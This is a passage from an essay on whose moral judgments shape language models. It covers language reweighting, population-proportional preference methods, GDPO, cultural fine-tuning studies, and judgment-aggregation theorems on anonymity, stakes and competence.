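Setting α to 1 leaves each language's share unchanged, while setting it to 0 makes all the shares equal. Many researchers report 1/α instead and call it the temperature.

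Suppose three languages make up 90, 9 and 1 percent of the text. Raising each share to the power α = 0.3 gives about 0.969, 0.486 and 0.251. Dividing each result by their sum, 1.706, gives new shares of about 57, 28 and 15 percent. This reduces the largest language's share from 90 times the smallest's to about 4 times.

The power 0.3 is still in use. *Latent Core Tokenizer* (2026) applies it to 104 languages, and *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) applies it to 200. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) uses the same kind of formula for a Southeast Asian collection in which English would otherwise make up 94.3 percent of the words.

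The formula doesn't include the number of speakers. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) measures each language's data in words, and *Latent Core Tokenizer* measures it in bytes. A language's new share can therefore be much too small or much too large for its number of speakers. In the table, a weight of 1 means a speaker has an equal share.

| Original text share | New share | Weight per speaker if speakers are 90%, 9% and 1% | Weight per speaker if speakers are 20%, 20% and 60% |
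|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 0.63 | 2.8 |
| 9% | 28% | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 15% | 15 | 0.25 |

The formula gives people unequal weight if each language's share of the text already matches its share of speakers. If the language with the least text has the most speakers, the formula reduces the inequality, but a speaker of the language with the most text still has about 12 times the weight of a speaker of the language with the least.

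Li, Xu and colleagues give figures for mT5, a multilingual model from Google, that show the second problem. Its source data had 162 billion tokens in Italian and 39 billion in Chinese. After reweighting with a power of 0.3, Italian made up 2.43 percent of the training mix and Chinese 1.67 percent. If Italian has about 70 million speakers and Chinese 1.1 billion, there was about 65 times as much text per Italian speaker as per Chinese speaker before reweighting, and 23 times as much afterwards.

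This kind of sampling also makes a model's predictions worse in languages with a lot of text. In *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), lowering the power from 0.7 to 0.3 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.47 to 8.42 in one language with a lot of text and reduced it from 3.55 to 3.22 in one with little.

Reweighting by language may also have little effect on answers in English. Under the formula for a perfectly fitted model, people who write in English get almost all the weight when the prompt is in English. Sampling Amharic text 90 times as often wouldn't change that, because Amharic text hardly ever contains English questions. A real model may carry opinions from one language into another, as some did in the experiment with Chinese state media, but the size of that effect can't be calculated from the sampling shares.

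### Proportional answers from comparisons

Developers can also try to correct the weighting in post-training, where people compare answers. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose a method for making a model give each answer about as often as people consider it best. The method needs no information about who made each comparison.

They define a group as everyone who ranks the same answer first. If w_k is the share of people whose favourite is answer k, and the model gives that answer with probability π_k, then population-proportional alignment requires

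π_k / w_k ≥ α

for every group. (This α is unrelated to the power used for languages.) With α = 1, every favourite appears exactly in proportion to its support. Their method also satisfies three other axioms:

- Monotonicity: moving an answer up in people's rankings never makes the model give it less often.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model favours it too.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that misreports its rankings can't push its favourite above a limit that depends on the group's size.

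The limit in the last axiom is loose in the worst case. A group with 20 percent of the people could get its favourite answer up to 60 percent of the time, though it would usually gain much less.

Comparisons don't directly reveal anyone's favourite answer, so the method estimates an upper bound on the size of each group that shares a favourite. Everyone whose favourite is answer k prefers k to every alternative, so their group can't be larger than k's support in its worst head-to-head comparison. If this bound is u_k, the method gives answer k with probability u_k divided by the sum of the bounds for all answers.

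Suppose people rank three verdicts on a white lie. Half rank them "wrong", "excusable", "kind". Another 30 percent rank them "excusable", "kind", "wrong", and the remaining 20 percent "kind", "excusable", "wrong".

| Verdict | Share who rank it first | Upper bound u | Proportional method | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50% | 0.5 | 41.7% | 0% |
| Excusable | 30% | 0.5 | 41.7% | 100% |
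| Kind | 20% | 0.2 | 16.7% | 0% |

Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the standard method always answers "excusable", the compromise (last column). The proportional method gives all three answers but overestimates support for "excusable", because comparisons can't show whether people rank it first or just above one other answer. With only two possible answers, this problem disappears and the method is exactly proportional.

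A lottery that picked a person at random and gave their favourite answer would fully satisfy all four axioms. But Kim and colleagues show that no method can reproduce this lottery from pairwise comparisons alone, because different sets of rankings can produce the same comparisons. With ten possible answers, no method limited to pairwise comparisons can guarantee every group more than a fifth of its proportional share.

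They also prove that a model can't both satisfy the proportional axiom and always choose an answer that beats every other by majority vote. Developers can adjust a setting to trade one property against the other. In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the most proportional setting gave every group at least 49 percent of its share, and its choices beat a randomly chosen film 60 percent of the time. The standard method's choices did so 78 percent of the time, but it gave at least one group nothing.

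Results with a language model were weaker. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated people's preferences among ten colours. The most proportional setting guaranteed groups only 9 percent of their shares, compared with almost zero for DPO. In a test on the style of answers, the figures were 50 percent for the most proportional setting and 38 percent for DPO, but GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences.

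In this method, the population is whoever supplies the comparisons, so people who supply more of them still get more weight. To represent the public, a developer would have to either recruit a balanced group of evaluators or identify the evaluators and apply correction factors.

Giving evaluators equal weight also doesn't determine which pairs of answers they should compare. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) discusses a result by Ge and colleagues (2024) that a simple reward model can score answer B above answer A even though every voter prefers A. This can happen because differences between answers that come up often in the comparisons influence the scores more than rare ones. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under idealised conditions, making every kind of difference equally common prevents this. But their voters are principles such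 as helpfulness and honesty, so the result applies more directly to conflicts between principles than to unequal weight among people.

### Training on a group's spread of opinions

An earlier method starts from the distribution of opinions that a developer wants. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, introduced group distributional preference optimisation, or GDPO. The model first picks a belief, such as "somewhat good", and then writes an answer that expresses it. If b is the belief, x the question and y the answer, then

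p(y | x) = Σ_b p(b | x) p(y | b, x).

One part of the training matches the beliefs to a target distribution, and the other uses DPO to teach the model which answer goes with each belief. Without this separation, conflicting judgments push the same probabilities in opposite directions, and the model tends to favor the majority.

Yao and colleagues used international survey questions that Durmus and colleagues had collected, along with dialogues that GPT-3.5 had written around them. They trained separate models for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. The table gives the average distance between the beliefs of their larger model (2.8 billion parameters) and each country's survey answers, where zero is a perfect match.

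| Country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

The written answers were less successful, and GPT-4o classified only 57 to 59 percent of them as containing the chosen belief. A minority can therefore have the right share of the chosen beliefs and still be left out of the answers users read.

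Each model represents the survey respondents of one country, so GDPO as tested doesn't determine how much weight different countries should have. In principle, a developer could set the target to a population-weighted average, such as 38 percent approval in the three-group example. This would avoid repeating scarce text, but would require opinion data on each question. Slocum and colleagues' separate entropy setting is also meant to produce proportional answers, but its proportions come from the raters' choices.

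### Fine-tuning towards neglected cultures

Two studies from September 2026 show how training that helps one group can harm others. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) told models to answer as people from 63 groups defined by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. They compared the answers with World Values Survey responses to one question about how important God is in people's lives.

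They then identified the five groups that each model simulated worst and trained the model on those groups' most common answers to non-religious questions. For Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, all five groups were American. The training set had only 1,180 examples. The table shows how the distance between Bielik's answers and real ones changed; negative numbers mean improvement.

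| Simulated people | Average change |
|---|---|
| Five targeted American groups | −16.8% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% |
| Chinese groups | +50.2% |

Training shifted the model's answers towards greater religiosity for almost everyone. This fit Slovaks, whose answers resemble Americans' on this question, but not the many Chinese respondents, more than half of the total, who had given God the lowest possible importance. The five groups the model simulated worst were all American before training and all older Chinese people afterwards. The average change across the 58 groups that training did not target was statistically insignificant, so a developer who looked only at that average would have missed the harm.

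The same approach failed on Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model. The five groups it simulated least accurately were Chinese, and training on their answers made it even less accurate for four of them. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the model's smaller size and earlier post-training may be responsible, but they couldn't separate these causes. They also tested only one survey question.

The correction treated the population as a set of survey subgroups. The selected subgroups supplied similar numbers of training answers regardless of their size, and only each subgroup's most common answer counted. People in those subgroups who gave a different answer therefore gained no weight from the correction.

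Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six models on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. This gives countries equal weight, so each person in Cyprus counts far more than each person in China. The researchers measured alignment by how closely a model's answers matched those of the people it was simulating. They measured diversity by how much its answers differed when it simulated people from different countries.

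After training, alignment improved for every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. Diversity scores, which had ranged from 17.5 to 31.2, fell below 11, compared with 37.9 for real people. Real respondents chose an average of 3.61 different options per question, while the trained models chose between 1.06 and 1.71. Leaving the United States and Australia out of the training data did not prevent the loss of diversity.

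In one example, 53.8 percent of people said they trusted people of other nationalities somewhat, but nearly all the trained models chose "do not trust very much" every time. For one simulated Nigerian, alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6 in a Qwen model. Using equal numbers of respondents from each country therefore did not make the countries' views equally distinct in the models' answers.

Both studies measured simulation accuracy, so they don't show whose judgments the models would favour by default. Zhang and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning. A method that trains on whole distributions, such as GDPO, might preserve more variety.

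### Equal people, equal groups and proportional answers

These methods pursue three different aims, and a model can achieve one without the others. The three-group example shows how far apart they are:

| Procedure | Weights of A, B, C | How often the model approves |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the text as it is | 70%, 25%, 5% | 67% |
| Equal weight per person | 20%, 30%, 50% | 38% |
| Equal weight per group | One-third each | 47% |
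| Equal weight per person, then strong sharpening | 20%, 30%, 50% | 0.7% |

Anonymity requires equal weight per person. Correction factors are meant to produce this, but they do so only if the writers in each group represent the rest of the group. Language sampling approaches equal weight per group as the exponent falls towards zero. Equal weight per group fails the permutation test, because each of the 20 people in A has two and a half times the weight of each of the 50 in C.

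Proportional voice concerns how the model turns the weights into answers. A typical post-training penalty can raise the odds to the power of 10, as in the last row. Everyone there still counts equally, but the 38 percent who approve almost disappear from the answers. In the first row, the answers are proportional to the text, but people count very unequally. Population-proportional alignment and GDPO address the step from weights to answers, so whether they also treat people equally depends on who supplied the comparisons or survey answers.

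The result of giving each group equal weight also depends on where the developer draws the boundaries. If the developer split C into two groups with the same opinions, each of the four groups would have a quarter of the weight. The model's approval rate would then fall from 47 to 40 percent, although nobody had changed their mind. Equal weight per person would still give 38 percent.

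## Whether equal weight is the right standard, and what it costs

Reweighting is worthwhile only if people's judgments ought to count equally, and philosophers and economists disagree about that. Equal weight also has a drawback, because a group that treats its members alike can't always reach a complete and consistent set of judgments on connected questions.

### What anonymity rules out

List and Pettit proved that this problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who judge at least two basic propositions, the conjunction of the two, and its negation. No aggregation rule meets all of these conditions:

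- Universal domain: the rule accepts every profile of fully rational judgment sets.
- Anonymity: who holds a judgment makes no difference.
- Systematicity: the group's view of a proposition depends only on who accepts it, and the same pattern of support has the same effect for every proposition.
- Full rationality: the group takes a side on every proposition, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever its judgments entail.

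The judgments of Ana, Ben and Carla prove it for three people. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many people accept it. Two people accept the duty to parents, two accept the duty to strangers, and two accept that adults don't have both. The group must therefore accept all three claims or none of them. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, it must accept the opposite of each, so it denies both duties but holds that adults have both, which is also a contradiction.

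List and Pettit extend the proof to larger odd groups by adding pairs of people. In each pair, one person accepts both duties and the other rejects both, so the three claims still have equal support. In an even group, people may split evenly over whether adults have both duties. The group must then accept both the claim that they do and its denial, or accept neither.

Systematicity is the condition most open to doubt, since a group might reasonably set a higher standard for some claims than for others. In *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) replaced it with a weaker condition, unbiasedness, which requires a rule to treat each proposition and its negation alike but allows different standards for different propositions. No anonymous rule meets this condition either if it must also accept every profile and always return rational results. The earlier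 rule that accepts a duty only if everyone does is anonymous and rational but biased, because one dissenter is enough to reject a duty.

Dietrich (2006), in *Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems*, proved another result without assuming systematicity. Suppose a group decides whether to adopt a complete package of judgments, such as "yes to parents, no to strangers", by looking only at who holds exactly that package. If the group's rule always returns rational results, and doesn't return the same result on every profile, it must be a dictatorship. This holds for any agenda with at least two propositions, apart from trivial cases such as a proposition and its restatement.

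Dietrich's condition is demanding. For example, it excludes choosing the most popular package, because a package's success would depend on how its opponents split among the other packages. Dietrich shows that the condition prevents people from reversing a group's decision by rephrasing the agenda in logically equivalent terms. But Dietrich also argues that independence conditions are questionable, because they stop a group from reasoning from premises to conclusions.

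### Ways to keep anonymity

A group can keep anonymity by giving up one of the other conditions. List and Pettit discuss several options, which would have these effects on Ana, Ben and Carla:

| Way out | What the group concludes | Condition it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain unless more than two-thirds agree | Nothing about either duty, or about both together | Completeness |
| Decide the two duties first | Adults have each duty, and therefore both | Systematicity |
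| Allow only certain profiles | The rule doesn't cover this profile | Universal domain |

The threshold for abstaining rises with the number of propositions. With k propositions, not counting negations separately, a group is guaranteed to be consistent if it accepts only claims with support above (k − 1)/k. Fewer than one person in k then dissents from each accepted claim, so at least one person accepts all of them, and that person's views are consistent. The threshold is two-thirds for three propositions and 99 percent for a hundred. A group that required 99 percent agreement would rarely reach a verdict on a disputed moral question.

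Deciding the premises first produces more verdicts. Dietrich proved that majority voting on the premises gives consistent results if they are logically independent, meaning any combination of answers to them is possible. But someone has to choose the premises, and that choice can determine the outcome.

In Dietrich's example, a cabinet considers three claims: the country can afford a deficit, if it can then education spending should rise, and education spending should rise. The cabinet is split into three equal camps. The first accepts all three claims, the second accepts only the first claim, and the third accepts only the second. If the ministers vote on the first and third claims, they reject the spending increase. If they vote on the first and second, they accept both, which together imply the increase. A chatbot that followed majority opinion might likewise give one verdict to a user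 who asked directly and another to a user who led it through the premises.

The third way to avoid the paradox works if people can be lined up so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. List (2002) showed this in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. If the group has an odd number of people, majority voting then returns the judgments of the person in the middle of the line, which are consistent.

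Ana, Ben and Carla cannot form such a line. Each disagrees with the other two about some proposition, so each would have to stand at an end. If Carla rejected both duties, the order Ana, Ben, Carla would work, and the group would adopt Ben's views. List and Pettit mention discussion as one way to bring opinions closer, but a developer can't choose what the writers of the training text think.

A language model can also give up deductive closure, and existing models seem to do so. As shown earlier, a perfectly fitted model can usually affirm each duty and usually deny that adults have both. List and Pettit consider this option unattractive, because it is hard to act on judgments whose implications contradict one another. But if a model already behaves this way, making it anonymous doesn't make it less consistent. The theorem matters more to a developer who wants a model to be both anonymous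 and fully coherent.

### Whether unequal weight buys consistency

A dictatorship is consistent, but giving people unequal weights does not bring a group partway to that consistency. As shown earlier, blocs with weights of 45, 35 and 20 that hold the judgments of Ana, Ben and Carla still produce the discursive dilemma, because any two blocs can outvote the third.

With weights of 70, 25 and 5, the contradiction disappears, but only because the largest bloc decides every answer, and only if its members agree. If 30 of its 70 points went to Ana's views, 20 to Ben's and 20 to Carla's, while the others kept their opinions, no set of judgments would have half the weight and the contradiction would return.

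Dietrich and List's theorem generalizes this. On the agenda with two duties, an unbiased rule that accepts every profile and always returns rational judgments must depend on a single person, whose judgments it either follows or reverses. So a moderately skewed model treats people unequally, and this doesn't make it consistent.

### The case for equal weight

One argument for equal weight starts from May's theorem of 1952, which concerns a choice between two options. As List and Pettit explain it, majority voting is the only procedure that meets four attractive minimal conditions. The procedure must work for any combination of votes, treat voters alike (anonymity), and treat the options alike (neutrality). It must also be positively responsive, which means that if an option is tied or ahead and a vote changes in its favour, that option wins.

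Anonymity means that only the number of votes for each option matters. If the numbers are equal, neutrality requires a tie, since swapping the options leaves the counts the same. Under positive responsiveness, one more vote for an option breaks the tie in its favor, and further votes for it can't undo the win.

May's theorem shows that anonymity fits well with other reasonable conditions when there is a single question. It no longer does when several questions are connected. Unbiasedness, which applies May's neutrality to each proposition and its negation, leads to Dietrich and List's impossibility result when combined with anonymity. May's theorem assumes anonymity, so it gives no independent reason to accept that condition.

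The usual reason for giving people's judgments equal weight is that people have equal moral standing. *Equality of power and fair public decision making* reports that political theorists widely consider equal weight for each person's opinion the defining feature of democracy, and it quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl on the "intrinsically equal worth" of all human beings. On this view, anyone who wants extra weight has to justify it to the others.

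Writing a lot is a poor reason to give more weight to someone's moral judgments. How much text a person contributes to the training data depends partly on literacy, free time, internet access and whether a crawler visits the sites they use. None of these gives a person's view of family duties a greater claim to influence. This is an argument against weighting judgments by share of text, even if exact equality is also wrong.

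### Unequal stakes

Equal standing doesn't necessarily imply equal power. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. They measure stakes by how the decision affects someone's flourishing, so feeling strongly about an issue doesn't by itself give someone a larger stake. On this view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election. They argue that when stakes differ greatly, equal votes are disrespectful to the people most affected, because those with little to lose can overrule them.

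Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, illustrate a problem with equal votes using three people and three decisions. Each decision matters a great deal to a different person, who favours it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, the group rejects all three proposals, so everyone loses on the matter they care about most. If votes are weighted by stake, and the most affected person's stake in each decision exceeds the other two's combined, the group accepts all three.

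Weighting votes by stakes can also prevent some inconsistencies. Suppose a road would reduce Ana's wellbeing by 10 units and raise Ben's and Carla's by 3 each. The road wins by two to one if votes count equally, but loses by 10 to 6 if each vote is weighted by the size of the voter's gain or loss. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that voting weighted by stakes ranks options by total benefit, provided that everyone votes according to their interests and the weights are set separately for each pair of options. The total can include extra weight for people who are badly off. Ranking by totals rules out cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

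This is consistent with the earlier results about skewed weights, because the procedure uses information about people's interests as well as their votes, and its weights change with the options. It also concerns choices between outcomes, whereas moral judgments are often about other people. Someone may condemn cruelty to animals without having any personal stake in it, while someone who profits from an injustice may have a large stake in it.

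Wealth raises a further worry, because a rich person may have property at stake in many decisions and so gain more influence. Angell and Huseby reply that the strength of an interest is not the same as the amount of money involved. A billionaire's investment may matter less than a poor community's loss of a site central to its way of life. They accept that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

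Angell and Huseby also discuss a rival proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), which gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. A developer could imitate this by giving every author's text the same total weight. A person who wrote only about family duties would then have more weight on that subject than someone who wrote equally about fifty subjects. Angell and Huseby reject the proposal because they think a person's weight on one decision shouldn't depend on their weight on others.

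A group's share of the training text may partly reflect how much it has at stake, because people often write about what affects them. But the match is unreliable. For example, a farmer without internet access may have a great deal at stake in a question about land rights and no weight in the model's answer.

### Unequal competence

If a moral question has a correct answer, it may seem sensible to give more weight to people who are more likely to find it. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, give the best weights for a question with two possible answers. If judges decide independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, a judge who is right with probability p should have a weight proportional to

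log(p/(1 − p)).

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A "yes" from such a judge multiplies the odds that "yes" is correct by p/(1 − p), and a "no" divides them by the same number. If the judges are independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add.

With natural logarithms, a judge who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41. Someone who guesses gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. In a group with one 90 percent judge and four 60 percent judges, the four have a combined weight of 1.62, so the most accurate rule always follows the 90 percent judge. That rule is right 90 percent of the time, while a majority vote of the five is right about 79 percent of the time.

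All of this assumes that moral questions have correct answers and that somebody knows how often each person finds them. Even for factual questions, Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability of the expert and majority rules*, call full knowledge of people's competence a very restrictive assumption. It is harder to meet for moral questions, because there are no agreed answers to score people against. A developer who used their own answers would mostly be measuring agreement with themselves, not reliability. If nobody can tell who is more reliable, and people are on the whole better than chance, the formula itself favours equal weights.

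People's moral judgments are also probably not independent of one another. Writers quote one another, attend the same schools and read the same scriptures, so a thousand posts that agree may provide much less evidence than a thousand independent judgments.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also have moral objections to weighting by competence. They reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, because knowledge gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. Publicly ranking adults by moral competence, they argue, would also humiliate those at the bottom. They would set a minimum standard, such as an age limit, and treat everyone above it alike.

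Experts could still have more influence by persuading others with reasons. This already happens in training text without any extra weight for the expert, since people who accept an argument may repeat it in their own writing. Brighouse and Fleurbaey do allow that giving better-informed people more power may be acceptable when everyone has the same interests and differs only in knowledge. So competence is a stronger reason to weight people's judgments unequally about the medical facts behind a moral dilemma than about the conflict between people's interests within it.

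### Ignoring everyone equally

Anonymity has a different weakness, which Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They describe an AI system as a function f that takes an input X and the preferences P₁, …, Pₙ of the people it affects. If

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = f(X),

the system ignores all of them, and it is perfectly anonymous. A chatbot whose developer wrote every moral verdict would therefore pass the permutation test, but only because nobody else had any influence.

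For this reason, and because people's stakes differ, Bachmann and colleagues doubt that anonymity alone is a meaningful requirement. They want conditions that guarantee people some influence. They suggest starting with participation, the condition that nobody should get a worse result by stating their preferences than by staying silent. They also propose measuring how often a system breaks such conditions, since no large model is likely to satisfy them perfectly.

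### Equal among whom

An equal-weight standard must specify which people it covers. In the three-group example, suppose that 20 members of C never write, but that they split over the act in the same proportions as the rest of C. Suppose also that 50 percent of the model's users belong to A, 30 percent to B and 20 percent to C.

| Population | Approval of the act |
|---|---|
| All living people, one vote each | 38% |
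| Everyone who wrote, one vote each | 42.5% |
| Users, one vote each | 56% |
| Cultures (A, B and C), one vote each | 47% |

Counting users reverses the majority verdict, even though everyone's opinion is the same in each row. There is a reason to count each population. Users deal with the model directly, but its advice can affect people who never use it. Writers supplied the text, though many of them are dead and none agreed to represent people who wrote nothing.

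One vote per culture protects small cultures from disappearing, but if one culture has a billion members and another has ten million, each member of the smaller one has 100 times the weight. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) studied the related problem of which weights would give every individual the same influence when groups of different sizes send delegates to a common body. If opinions vary independently from person to person, a delegate's weight should grow with the square root of the group's size, which here means a ratio of 10 to 1. But if opinion divides along group lines, weights should soon become proportional to population, at 100 to 1. Moral opinions differ between cultures on many questions, so giving people equal influence seems to favour weights closer to proportional.

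The best argument for giving each culture one vote may be that if a billion people learned a judgment from the same tradition, their agreement is weaker evidence that it is true than a billion independent judgments would be. That could justify giving each person's judgment less weight as evidence, but it doesn't reduce anyone's claim to a say.

In a 2020 paper on social choice and AI ethics, Seth Baum raised the more basic problem of standing, which is whose views a system should include at all. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025; a different Baum) follows that paper in treating standing as a moral decision that developers make before they count any opinions. A vote can't settle it without circularity, because someone would first have to decide who may vote.

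Giving people power according to their stakes is one way out of the circle, because the same principle then determines both who belongs to the population and how much they count. Brighouse and Fleurbaey extend this to children, future generations and others who can't speak for themselves, and would give their share of power to suitable trustees. But someone still has to estimate the stakes and choose the trustees.

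On some questions, only one person's judgment may need to count. Baum and Slavkovik describe someone who considers nudity wrong and wants their phone to block it. Averaging over millions of other users would override that person's choice about their own device. They trace the idea to the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that individuals should have the final say on certain matters and showed that even this limited right can conflict with other desirable requirements for group decisions.

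### When a majority wins nearly everything

Equal weight also doesn't guarantee that a minority gets its share of decisions. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined a method that other researchers proposed for the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should save. The method represents each person by a preference vector, a list of numbers for how much they care about features such as passengers' ages. It then averages the vectors with equal weight and uses the result to decide new cases.

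Feffer and colleagues imagine a majority and a minority, each internally united. If the minority is a fraction α of the population and φ is the angle between the two groups' vectors, the average lies at an angle δ from the majority's vector, where

tan δ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).

Under their assumption that cases vary equally in every direction, the minority wins a fraction δ/φ of the cases on which the groups disagree. For a minority of 30 percent, this gives:

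| Angle between the groups | Cases on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 4.3% |

The minority loses the most when it disagrees most strongly with the majority, because vectors that point in nearly opposite directions almost cancel out, and the remainder points in the majority's direction.

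If people can misreport their preferences, the outcome may be worse, because the majority can exaggerate its position just enough to offset the minority's vector. Whenever there is a stable outcome in which each group sticks to one report, the majority wins every dispute. Real groups are less united than the groups in this model, but Feffer and colleagues argue that disagreement within groups doesn't remove the problem.

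Under a random dictatorship, the lottery over people described earlier, a 30 percent minority would win 30 percent of the disputes. Feffer (2023) notes in a summary of the work that people may dislike being at the mercy of a stranger, even if the lottery is mathematically fair. If the lottery picked one person for a whole conversation, the answers would be consistent within it, but a user who asked again the next day might get the opposite answer.

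Another remedy is to give groups proportional influence over a series of decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests five rules designed to do this, using Moral Machine data. Approval voting, which picks the option with the most approvals, agreed with a single model trained on everyone's combined data in 84 percent of rounds. Approval voting and the combined model both agreed less often with the proportional rules, which spread satisfaction much more equally and left voters at the 25th percentile better off. The combined model resembles a reward model trained on pooled labels, so pooling may favour majorities even when everyone supplies the same number of labels.

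### Whether counting opinions can settle what is right

All these proposals take people's opinions as input, and those opinions can be wrong. In a society where most people accepted slavery, a majority vote with equal weights would have approved it. If moral claims can be true or false independently of what people think, then how we weight people's opinions doesn't affect which claims are true.

Baum and Slavkovik add that developers who count opinions still have to do moral reasoning. One of their examples is a system that decides whether to remove "Napalm Girl", a famous war photograph of a naked child. Suppose 60 percent of people would leave it up. Before using that result, the developer has to decide whether Phan Thi Kim Phúc, who was that child, should have more say than a stranger, and whether a majority may override a concern for a child's dignity. Hiding these decisions inside a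 trained model only makes them harder to examine.

The best reply is to grant all of this and defend aggregation only as a fair way to choose how a shared system behaves. People who disagree about morality have to share some systems, and nobody can prove to the others which moral theory is right. Counting their opinions can be fair even if the result is wrong, just as an election can be fair even if the government it produces turns out to be mistaken. The alternative is usually the developer's own opinion, which is just as fallible and leaves everyone else out.

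Baum and Slavkovik don't reject aggregation either, but they ask designers to state their assumptions, let people challenge them, and be ready to revise them. Weights that come from people's share of the training text fail even this modest standard, because nobody chose them, nobody can say exactly what they are, and the people with the least weight have no way to object.
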